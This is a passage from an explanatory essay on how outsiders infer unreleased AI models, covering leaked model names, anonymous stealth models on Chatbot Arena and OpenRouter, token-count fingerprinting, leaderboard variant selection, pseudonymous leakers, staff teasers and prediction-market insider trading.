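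Even a sighting shortly before a release is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI releases models so often. In the 126 days between 5 March and 9 July 2026, it followed GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Someone who picked a random day in that period and predicted a release within two weeks would have been right about 22% of the time. Three of the six OpenAI sightings in the table came within two weeks of the model's release. An increase from 22% to 50% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 3.5, and the real ratio may be lower, because sightings that aren't followed by a release get less press.

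A release forecast based on a model's name can fail, as happened with GPT-5.6. By 1 June, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of a release by the end of the month at 80–89%, according to TokenMix's *GPT-5.6 Is Real (a Codex Log Says So)* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) reported that the US administration then asked OpenAI to stagger the release. The rollout in ChatGPT began on 9 July, a delay nobody could have predicted from a routing log.

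### Dates and knowledge cutoffs

Many names contain a date, but companies use these dates differently. The GPT-5 string contained the date 13 July, 25 days before the release, so the date probably identified a saved version of the model. The "11-2025" in Google's string matched the month of the launch, as TestingCatalog had predicted.

The date in "claude-sonnet-5@20260203" is harder to explain. The screenshot was already circulating the weekend before 3 February, so the date was still in the future, though Intelligibberish took it for the date of a build or a saved version. It may have been a placeholder, or a planned launch date that Anthropic missed by two weeks.

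A model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, can only rule out possibilities. If a test model reliably knows about an event in June, its developer cannot have finished training it in May. The cutoff does not show how soon a release will follow. Google released Gemini 3 Pro ten months after its stated cutoff of January 2025. It gives the same cutoff for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an outsider could not have told the two apart by cutoff alone. Asking a model for its cutoff is even less reliable, because models often get such questions about themselves wrong.

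### What a name reveals about capability

Names often indicate a size class. "Mini" and "Flash" are smaller, cheaper models at OpenAI and Google, and Sonnet is the middle of Anthropic's range, below Opus. Version numbers are less reliable. WaveSpeed's *Claude Sonnet 5 API Watch*, a vendor's blog post, says that Anthropic renamed the February model and released it as Sonnet 4.6. The dates fit, but the account isn't from Anthropic. If it is right, the earlier name indicated the correct size class but the wrong generation, and the "5" misled anyone who took it as a sign of a large improvement.

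The real Sonnet 5 was not a frontier model either. When Anthropic made it the default for free users, the company already had the stronger Mythos and Fable models.

The code around a model name sometimes hints at a feature, but the hint can mislead. The first version of the Codex proposal suggested that GPT-5.4 would handle full-resolution images in a way earlier models could not. The edited version applied the feature to GPT-5.3-Codex, which was already on sale.

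Outsiders learn more when they can use the model. On 22 April 2026, some Codex customers briefly saw what was apparently OpenAI's internal model menu, and a few sent requests to GPT-5.5 before the company cut off access. PiunikaWeb reported one developer's claim that the model had solved in three minutes a problem that had held him up for four hours. This is evidence of capability, but nobody knows how many people tried the model and got unimpressive results, or whether GPT-5.4 would have solved the problem too.

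Differences seen in A/B tests also don't prove that a company is running a new model. In November 2025, users noticed that Gemini's mobile app drew different pictures from its website, and TestingCatalog reported their suspicion that the app was already running Gemini 3. Google released the model five days later. But a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and a company may be testing new instructions or settings for an old model. Users would need to repeat the same request many times on both versions before they could attribute the difference to a new model.

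The most capable models may leave no such trace. On 19 July 2025, the day the GPT-5 string became public, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei wrote that the company had an experimental model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI did not plan to release anything that good at mathematics for several months. Outsiders learned from the string about the model OpenAI was preparing to sell, but they learned about the model that was stronger at mathematics only because OpenAI announced it.

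The Codex menu of April 2026 is a partial exception. Besides GPT-5.5, it listed "oai-2.1", "arcanine" and several versions of "glacier-alpha", none of which became a product name. They may have referred to stronger models for internal deployment, discarded experiments or early versions of GPT-5.5, but outsiders can't tell which from the names.

### False alarms and how to check a claim

Old names are a common source of error. In July 2026, RESONEO's *Weekly summary · 2026-W30* (2026), which draws on a tracker of more than 2,400 ChatGPT gates, reported that configuration files had exposed "unreleased models" such as GPT-5-pro and o4-mini, but OpenAI had released both in 2025. The names came from a list of permissions for business accounts, which has to include old models as well as new ones. RESONEO added that the names might be internal placeholders, but a check of OpenAI's release notes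 would have shown that both models were already out.

People also invent details about models whose names are real. Within days of the Sonnet 5 screenshot, people were sharing a benchmark score of 82.1% and a price "50% cheaper" than Opus 4.5, which they gave as $7.50 instead of $75, although half of $75 is $37.50. TokenMix found the same pattern with GPT-5.6, where one log entry led to a series of articles that gave made-up specifications and mostly linked to each other.

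Screenshots are easy to forge because anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser, and faking a model menu takes about a minute. A finder who wants to be believed should therefore publish the file itself, with its address and download time, so that others can fetch the same version. For a repository, the finder should provide a link to the exact change and, ideally, an independent copy, because engineers can overwrite the public history, as OpenAI's did with the GPT-5.4 line. For an endpoint, the finder should publish the full request, along with the responses for released and invented models.

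Some claims turn out to be true even though few people could check them. The GPT-5.6 entry disappeared within minutes, so almost everyone had to rely on the person who reported it, and the report turned out to be right. A single screenshot that nobody can reproduce deserves some weight if the finder has a good record, but much less than a string that a second person has found in the same file.

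## What can be learned from anonymous models on public comparison sites?

Anonymous test models, also called stealth models, let outsiders test for themselves what an unreleased model can do, which few other signals allow. A name in app code, for example, shows that a model is coming, but outsiders can rarely try the model itself. Anyone can use a stealth model, although its developer does not identify itself. Some stealth models appear on comparison arenas. Others appear on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers reach many companies' models through one interface, and are usually free.

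### How an arena turns votes into scores

The best-known arena is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, which opened in April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A user types any question, reads two answers side by side, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It also filters out conversations that mention a model or company by name, so users can't sway the results by getting a model to identify itself and then voting for their favourite company.

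Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model one score and chooses the scores that best fit all the votes together. If model A's score is d points above model B's, then

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With no gap, A has a 50% chance of winning a vote. With a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the votes. Even with a gap of 400 points, B should still win one vote in eleven. Only the differences between scores matter, as with the ECI.

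Outsiders can't look up an unreleased model's score because, according to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site publishes results only for publicly available models. They have to rely on their own comparisons, and a small number of these provides only weak evidence. Suppose a tester asks 20 questions and prefers the anonymous model to the best public one on 13 of them. A model that is 100 points better would do at least that well about 56% of the time, and a model that is no better would do so about 13% of the time. The likelihood ratio is a little over 4, which would raise the tester's belief that the model is 100 points better from 20% to about 50%. This calculation assumes the tester reports every result, but people on social media mostly post the impressive ones.

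### The gpt2-chatbot case

In late April 2024, a model called gpt2-chatbot appeared in the arena without announcement. GPT-2 was an OpenAI model from 2019, far too weak to produce the answers users were getting. The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* collected their reactions. Andrew Gao, an AI researcher at Stanford, reported that the model had solved a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad on the first try. Other users had it write a Snake game and draw a unicorn. Chase McCoy, an engineer at CodeGen, said it did better than Claude Opus and the latest GPT-4 on all the coding prompts his company used to test new models. But some testers found that it made things up more often than GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's best model at the time.

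Many people guessed the anonymous model was GPT-4.5 or even GPT-5. Fairly good clues already pointed to OpenAI as the developer. The model appeared to use OpenAI's tokenizer, the software that splits text into the fragments a model processes, and when asked, it identified itself as ChatGPT and "based on GPT-4". Sam Altman added to the speculation by posting that he had "a soft spot for gpt2". The Decoder still thought a lesser-known group might have released the model to attract attention.

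An error message showed that the anonymous model gpt2-chatbot came from OpenAI. Willison (2024), in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*, reported on 8 May that the arena had passed on the original text of a 429 error, which contained details of OpenAI's own platform. Services send this error when a user makes too many requests. By then the model had returned under a new name and appeared only in random match-ups. On 13 May OpenAI released GPT-4o, and one of its researchers said that the company had been testing a version of it in the arena.

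Users had identified the right company, but the model was not the new generation many had expected. OpenAI said GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, and was faster and cheaper. The Olympiad problem was a single success, and the problem might have been in the model's training data.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

Users noticed gpt2-chatbot because of its odd name, but developers test many more models in the arena than users notice. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count these models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The team combined records of 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected a further 5,800 random match-ups from January to March 2025, including the models' answers about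 their own identity.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private variants from Meta on Chatbot Arena, all in the month before Meta released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. It found another 16 from Meta on the arena's separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped, so a company could test many and release the one with the best result.

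This selection raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer submits 27 copies of the same model. Different users ask each copy different questions, so the scores scatter around the true value by chance. If their standard deviation is 10 points, the highest of the 27 will on average be about two standard deviations, or 20 points, too high. A 20-point difference corresponds to winning 53% of votes instead of 50%. The excess grows slowly with the number of copies. The best of 2 would be about 6 points too high, the best of 10 about 15, and the best of 50 about 22.

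A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic for the score of a model with few votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 10, and two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. Four other models ranked between the two copies, so anyone who ignored the margins would have thought that one copy was clearly better.

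LMArena disputed the size of the effect. In its simulation, the best of 50 identical submissions scored only about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. The two sides' figures are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of a score is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 10 points after 1,200 votes and about 6 after 3,000. After 3,000 votes, the best of 50 would therefore be about 14 points too high, not far from LMArena's result.

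The larger figures from Singh and colleagues are harder to defend as an estimate of chance alone. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, and their main text about 50 for 20. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes chance with real differences in quality, and that helping a developer find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job. Real differences can be large. When Singh and colleagues tested two different versions of a bigger Cohere model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine models in between.

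LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. It did not dispute the number of Meta's variants. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, said that an earlier reply from the site had avoided the problem of selection. He pointed out that publishing the withheld scores would help the public understand how well each company is doing. The scores of the 26 or more variants Meta discarded would have been better evidence of its progress than the score of the one it kept.

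Frequent testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the arena's votes and questions. When they trained a small model partly on arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions from the arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result might not carry over to human votes. If it carries over even partly, some of a model's arena score reflects training on the kinds of questions arena users ask.

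### Llama 4 Maverick

LMArena's defence of selection works only if the developer releases the variant it tested. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled users because the model they had downloaded did not seem that good. Meta had entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality", according to the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. When LMArena added the released version, that version ranked 32nd.

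This error was much larger than chance selection would produce. The voters probably did prefer the experimental version's answers. But its rank applied to a model that the public could not get, and friendly, well-formatted answers can win votes without being more accurate.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model, and changed its rules to require reproducible results. After *The Leaderboard Illusion* was published, it said it would also mark retired models and state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, LMArena would label the score "provisional" until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. New votes help because the original selection doesn't affect them. If a score is 20 points too high at release, as many new votes as it had at release should reduce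 the excess to about 10.

### The stealth models of 2026

In 2026 the most discussed anonymous models appeared on OpenRouter, where users can give a model long programming jobs as well as compare single answers. Three of them came from Chinese companies.

Pony Alpha appeared on 6 February and processed over 40 billion tokens on its first day, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Six days later Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, confirmed that the model was GLM-5. In its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), the company says that 25% of users had guessed Claude Sonnet 5, 20% DeepSeek, 10% Grok and the rest GLM-5. Zhipu calls the count preliminary and does not explain its method. Claude may have been a popular guess partly because of the error log that had set off rumours about Sonnet 5 days before.

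The users who mistook GLM-5 for a new Claude had recognized a good model, but their guesses didn't show that it matched the best ones. Zhipu took the guesses as proof that Chinese models could compete at the frontier, but the results in its report are mixed. On SWE-rebench, which uses recent problems from real software projects, GLM-5 solved 42.1%, compared with 52.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 41.3% for Zhipu's previous model, GLM-4.7. It improved much more on other tests, by about 20% on average across eight benchmarks.

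Hunter Alpha followed on 11 March. Many users concluded that it was DeepSeek's V4 model, which was widely expected soon. In tests for Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, the chatbot described itself as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data. Both answers seemed to fit DeepSeek. On 18 March, the day the Reuters story appeared, the phone maker Xiaomi said that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro, as The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reported. Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher, runs the team that built it.

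Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August and soon became the most used model on OpenRouter, with more than double DeepSeek's usage. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* cites a Bloomberg report that it was the biggest launch in OpenRouter's history. On 26 August, Zhipu confirmed that the model was its own GLM-5.3-Flash. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* explains that it has 320 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the company's existing flagship, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion. Ox Alpha's popularity was weak evidence of capability, because Zhipu gave away up to 100 trillion tokens a day for a week, according to the newsletter article *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*.

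| Made-up name | First seen | Prominent guess | Actual model | Time until confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-chatbot | Late April 2024 | GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | About 2 weeks |
| Pony Alpha | 6 February 2026 | GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek V4 | Zhipu's GLM-5 | 6 days |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Test build of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro | 7 days |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August 2026 | A Zhipu model | Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 days |

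### Counting tokens

The most useful method for identifying these models was counting tokens. Developers usually keep the same tokenizer for years, and each tokenizer splits text differently. Online services charge by the token and normally report how many each request used, so a tester can compare those counts with the counts that known tokenizers produce for the same text. Many of these tokenizers are free to download.

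In *Identifying Pony Alpha*, the blogger davedean (2026) explains how to measure the number of tokens a model uses for a piece of text. The reported total includes hidden instructions of unknown length, so the tester subtracts the total for one request from the total for another. If "Hello" uses 2,014 tokens and "Hello elephant" uses 2,018, then "elephant" takes four. He measured 17 pieces of text this way and compared the results with four tokenizers. GLM-4's matched on 16, Qwen's on 11, and DeepSeek's and Llama's on 10 each.

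The result was clearer than the raw totals suggest. Six of the texts, including "Hello, world!", had the same token count under all four tokenizers, so they could not help tell them apart. On ten others the counts differed, and GLM-4's tokenizer matched Pony Alpha's count on all ten, while no other tokenizer matched on more than five. A row of 15 digits, for example, took nine tokens in Pony Alpha and GLM-4, 15 in Qwen, and five in DeepSeek and Llama. The remaining text, three emoji, took seven tokens in Pony Alpha and nine in GLM-4. Davedean took this difference as a sign of a slightly updated tokenizer and therefore of a new model. He concluded that it was probably GLM-5, partly because Zhipu was expected to release that model in February. The token counts alone could not have distinguished GLM-5 from a minor update such as a "GLM-4.8".

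Two days before Zhipu's confirmation, the research firm CTGT found that Ox Alpha matched the GLM-5 series on all 11 of its tests, but the match identified only the family. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) later found that the token counts of GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2 differed by the same fixed amount on every text, so nobody could have told from the counts that Ox Alpha was the smaller model.

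Chen also tested the method more generally on 24 pairs of models. He sent 30 texts to each pair and calculated the share of texts on which the difference in token counts equalled the most common difference for that pair. In the first 12 pairs, a threshold of 0.725 perfectly separated models of the same family from unrelated ones. He then applied the same threshold to 12 new pairs. Only six gave enough usable data, and the method recognised two of the four same-family pairs among them. It missed a Qwen pair and a DeepSeek pair, and Chen could not determine why from the experiment.

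A mismatch is therefore weak evidence that a stealth model is *not* from a certain developer. A match is much stronger evidence that it is, since neither of the two unrelated pairs passed the threshold, though two pairs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Gemini models often returned no token counts, and any service could report false ones. A company can also adopt another company's open tokenizer, or build its product on another company's open model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used a different method and found a likely case of a product built on another company's model. He repeatedly asked models in four languages for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and compared how often each answer came up. The answers from one company's flagship model were statistically indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model. Such a test can correctly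 identify the underlying model and still mislead testers about whose product it is.

### Server behaviour, cutoffs and self-description

Error messages and technical limits can show whose servers a model runs on. Ox Alpha's server returned the same unusual error about "incorrect role information" as Zhipu's own service. It also rejected any temperature, a setting for how random the answers are, above 1.0. The Next Web notes that this limit matched Zhipu's and ruled out Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such details are convincing when they are rare, as OpenAI's error message was in 2024. But an intermediary can impose its own limits, and once a model's weights are public, anyone can host it. The method works best for unreleased models, which few companies besides the developer can run.

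A model's knowledge cutoff is a much less specific clue to who developed it, because it can only rule developers out. Hunter Alpha's stated cutoff of May 2025 was consistent with both Xiaomi and DeepSeek.

Asking an anonymous model who made it gives mixed results. Under certain prompts Pony Alpha correctly answered that it was a GLM model, and gpt2-chatbot named the right company. Hunter Alpha's answer was true but would have fitted any Chinese developer. A model can also learn to give another model's name if it is trained on that model's conversations, and developers can instruct a model how to answer. Ox Alpha, for example, had hidden instructions not to reveal anything about its origin.

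Testers could easily have misjudged Ox Alpha's country of origin from its answers to political questions. CTGT found that it answered like an American model on Xinjiang and Taiwan, the usual test topics. Its restrictions were concentrated on seven other topics, including Xi Jinping personally. It refused one question about the dissident Liu Xiaobo, then answered it in full when asked again with the same settings.

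### What developers choose to show

All four anonymous models in the table had a confirmed developer within about two weeks, and the Zhipu and OpenAI models were released when their developers were confirmed. The table omits models that developers quietly dropped, but the timing makes sense because a stealth test provides feedback from real users, and free publicity if they like the model, which are both most valuable just before a launch. An anonymous model that performs well is therefore good evidence that a company is about to release a model, and outsiders can often identify the company from token counts or server errors.

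An anonymous model on a public comparison site is poor evidence of the best model its developer has. The developer decides which model to submit, which variant to keep and when to withdraw it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August 2026, Zhipu let anyone use GLM-5.3-Flash anonymously but delayed publishing the weights of the full GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks. A company that considers a model too dangerous or too valuable to release has even less reason to put it on a public test site, so outsiders can infer almost nothing about what a company is using internally from the absence of an impressive anonymous model.

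## How reliable are leaker accounts, staff hints and hiring?

Many people at an AI company know about a model before the public does, and some of them share what they know. A few post under false names, others hint at it under their own, and at least one has bet money on what they knew. The company also reveals information when it advertises jobs, buys training data or loses staff. Outsiders can't test these signals the way they can test an anonymous model on OpenRouter, so they have to judge them by how accurate similar signals have been in the past.

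### Jimmy Apples and the strawberry account

Jimmy Apples, a pseudonymous X account that posts about OpenAI, announced on 18 September 2023 that "AGI has been achieved internally". According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, most people did not believe the claim, but some thought it might be true because the account had earlier predicted GPT-4's release date. The account had also mentioned an OpenAI model called Gobi months before The Information reported on it.

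Sam Altman repeated the sentence on Reddit a week later. It was his first comment there in seven years, according to Cheung (2023) in *Sam Altman teases AGI*. DailyAI reported that he soon edited the comment to say that he was "just memeing" and that nobody would announce AGI that way.

Two days after Altman's comment, *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally* (Jorterder, 2023) concluded that the account belonged to a credible insider. A commenter objected that Jimmy Apples deleted its posts every few months, so anyone checking its record had to rely on other people's memories and screenshots. The commenter also suspected a trick that sports fans use on Twitter, which usually involves posting a prediction for every possible result and later deleting the wrong ones.

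The other famous account, iruletheworldmo, became popular in August 2024, after the press had reported on OpenAI's Strawberry project. It posted strawberries, memes and specific release dates. Altman replied to one of its posts, which persuaded many readers that it had inside knowledge. The personal blog I Like Kill Nerds (2024) noted a theory that the account was run by GPT-5, or by several OpenAI employees trying to create excitement.

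| Account | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Apples | GPT-4's release date, before March 2023 | Reportedly correct |
| Jimmy Apples | OpenAI has a model called Gobi | The Information later reported the same name, but OpenAI never released a product called Gobi |
| Jimmy Apples, according to the commenter | GPT-5 finished training in October 2022, with 125 trillion parameters | Almost certainly false. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 |
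| Jimmy Apples | AGI has been achieved internally, 18 September 2023 | Never confirmed |
| iruletheworldmo | GPT-5 will launch "tomorrow", August 2024 | False. OpenAI released GPT-5 a year later |

The codename Gobi is the best evidence that Jimmy Apples had a real source, because an outsider would have been very unlikely to guess it. But someone who knows a codename or a launch date may not know how good the model is. Marketing and customer support staff have to know launch dates, for example, but may never have seen a test result.

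The AGI claim is also hard to score because people disagree about what the term means. To get around this, a play-money prediction market, *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025*, had traders bet on whether it would emerge before 2026 that a major developer had *believed* it had AGI before October 2023. In August 2025 they put the chance at 10%. This wording was still disputable, since one trader was betting on "yes" because some people think GPT models already count as AGI.

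Vahid Kazemi, an OpenAI employee, made nearly the same claim in December 2024. He wrote that "we have already achieved AGI" and that o1 made this even clearer, but added that OpenAI had not built something better than any human at any task (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*). Anyone could pay to use o1 by then, so an insider who says a company has AGI may be describing a model no better than the ones on sale.

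### How to score a leaker

Anyone scoring a leaker's predictions has to fix the claim and its deadline before the outcome is known. "Something big is coming" will always come true eventually, whereas "OpenAI will release GPT-5 to the public by 31 August" can turn out to be false. Someone also has to save each post on the day it appears, so that it still counts if the account later deletes it.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared error of the stated probabilities:

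Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)².

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an account posts ten times that OpenAI will release a model within two weeks. Leakers rarely give probabilities, but these posts sound confident, so the scorer enters 90% for each. Three come true, and the owner deletes the other seven. The account's Brier score is an almost perfect 0.01 on the three remaining posts, but (3 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.57 on all ten, which is much worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time.

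The account should also beat a forecaster who knows only how often OpenAI releases models. In the spring and early summer of 2026, a random two-week prediction would have been right about 22% of the time. A forecaster who answered 22% to all ten questions would have scored (3 × 0.61 + 7 × 0.05) / 10, or about 0.22.

The account's posts might still contain useful information, since 30% of them came true, compared with 22% of random guesses. But a reader who treated every post as a 30% forecast would have scored 0.21, hardly better than the forecaster who used no leaks. Ten random guesses would produce three or more hits about 38% of the time, so the difference could easily be luck.

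Luck matters even more when readers choose whom to follow based on past hits. If a thousand accounts each have a one-in-ten chance of guessing a release date, about ten will get two in a row and about one will get three. That account will look like an insider's even if it was only guessing. It is therefore fairer to judge an account only on the predictions it makes after the reader first notices it, which leaves out the hits that made it famous.

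### Hints from staff

Named employees have a reputation to lose, and outsiders know they work at the company. But most of their hints are too vague to be wrong. On 7 August 2024, Altman posted a photograph of strawberries with the words "i love summer in the garden", which Everyday AI took as a tease for Project Strawberry. OpenAI released the o1 preview 36 days later. The photograph suggested that the company was happy for people to talk about the project, but the codename was already public, and the post gave no date or hint of what the model could do.

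Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, was more specific. In March 2024, on the anniversary of GPT-4's release, he wrote in a post quoted by Willison that the past year would prove "the slowest 12 months of AI progress for quite some time to come". Epoch AI later found that progress on the ECI had nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024, so he was right at least on that measure. He may have known about OpenAI's work on reasoning, or he may have been an optimist whose forecast came true. Either way, his forecast was about the whole field, so an outsider could not have used it to infer which company would improve or when.

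Hints from OpenAI staff became much more dramatic around the start of 2025. On 4 January, Altman posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology advances too fast for anyone to predict what follows. He said the story was about either the idea that we live in a simulation or the difficulty of knowing when AI progress takes off. That month Stephen McAleer, an OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that he missed doing AI research when "we didn't know how to create superintelligence".

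On 20 January, Altman complained that the hype on Twitter was out of control. He wrote that OpenAI would not deploy AGI the next month, "nor have we built it", and asked people to cut their expectations by a factor of 100. Over the next two weeks, the company released Operator, o3-mini (a small reasoning model) and Deep Research, which were useful products but not AGI.

The denial was better evidence than the story because it made a claim that later events could contradict. It also went against what Altman might have been expected to want, since excitement helps OpenAI attract customers and investors. He wrote the two posts 16 days apart, presumably with much the same knowledge of OpenAI's models, so outsiders should infer little from a cryptic post.

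If hints reveal capability, they should differ between strong and weak releases, and GPT-5 is a useful test. On the evening before its launch in August 2025, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*. *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?* (Smith, 2025) reported that at the launch he likened GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD. Quartz described widespread disappointment among users, who shared examples of the model's basic mistakes, such as a map that labelled Oklahoma "Gelahbrin". GPT-5 still set a record on the ECI, but its score was exactly on the trend line.

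Google's Gemini 3 got a better reception three months later. Within two weeks of its launch, Altman had declared a "code red" at OpenAI to improve ChatGPT. There was also plenty of excitement before the launch, as the title of *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* (Goldman, 2025) suggests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had posted only two "thinking" emojis in response to betting odds on the launch date, according to *Google Gemini 3 Dropping This Month?* (Malik, 2025).

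The more dramatic teaser came before the more disappointing model, but two releases can't establish a pattern, and Altman and Pichai may just have different styles. A better test would collect one company's posts before many launches, have people rate how excited they sound without knowing which model followed, and compare the ratings with each model's distance from the ECI trend line. Until someone finds a link, an excited post probably has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it is almost no evidence that the model is unusually capable.

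### Bets on release dates

People who know a release date can also profit from it on prediction markets such as Polymarket. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 75 cents implies a probability of about 75%. Just before GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025, Polymarket prices implied a 75% chance of release by 10 August, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*. The article mentioned speculation that large purchases from new accounts came from insiders.

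There is good evidence that some insiders trade on prediction markets. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on them, according to a WIRED story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not disclose which bets the employee made.

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so outsiders can see what each account, or wallet, has bought, though not who owns it. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspicious. These were bets on OpenAI events since March 2023, including the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

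Smaller cases are harder to judge. The Information found four accounts that together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two days before that deadline. In *Prediction markets*, The Deep View doubted that anyone with access to OpenAI's plans would risk such a valuable job for a few thousand dollars. The dismissal shows that at least one employee took such a risk, but it doesn't show that these four accounts belonged to insiders. OpenAI releases models so often that a bet on a release within the next week or two has a reasonable chance of winning even without inside information.

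In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets on all kinds of events from February 2024 to February 2026. They looked for signs of informed trading, such as unusually large bets shortly before an event. They flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in profit. Profitability was one of the five signs they looked for, so the screen favoured winners. They acknowledge that they can't rule out coincidence without knowing what each trader knew.

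A Google insider trading case is easy to overstate as evidence about AI models. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer who allegedly made about $1.2 million by trading on confidential company information as "AlphaRaccoon", according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* explains that the alleged trades concerned Google's yearly ranking of popular searches. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* says the same wallet had earlier made over $150,000 betting on when Gemini 3 would launch. The model's name had been visible in public code for months, so a correct bet on Gemini doesn't prove inside knowledge.

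For an outsider, the important question is whether the price moved before the news did. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, defines a score for this:

leakage score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price).

If a contract opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 cents just before the news and then pays $1, half of the price movement came before the news, so the score is 0.5. Nechepurenko started with 12,708 markets on military, corporate and regulatory events but could calculate the score for only 88. Only 12 of those scores stayed reasonably stable when he shifted the assumed time of the news.

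Much of the difficulty lies in deciding when an event became public, especially for AI models. In *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*, Miller (2026) reports that the prediction-market price of a GPT-5.5 release by 23 April 2026 rose from 64% to 93% within a week. Miller attributes the rise to the leaked Codex menu, so the price mostly repeated a signal that was already public and should not count as separate evidence. Treating OpenAI's announcement as the first public news would make it look as if traders had known in advance.

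A sharp price rise without any visible leak would be more informative. Nechepurenko cites a study of Polymarket's full trading history, which found that most of the movement in prices towards the right answer came from about 3% of accounts. A few informed traders can therefore make a price accurate even when almost everyone else is guessing. The failed June forecast for GPT-5.6 showed that they can't foresee everything.

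Most of these bets are about timing. The rules of one GPT-5 contract, reproduced in Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 7?*, counted only a release to the general public, not a closed test. OpenAI could have used a far stronger model internally for a year without affecting the payout.

Traders also bet on which company will have the best model, usually as measured by LMArena's rankings. During the GPT-5 launch, Google's odds in one such market jumped from 30% to 80% within minutes, according to *PEOPLE ARE ROASTING GPT-5*, from the newsletter ChatGPT Junkie. The source is weak, but if its figures are right, traders predicted GPT-5's release date quite well but misjudged how it would compare with Google's model.

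### Watching the red-teamers

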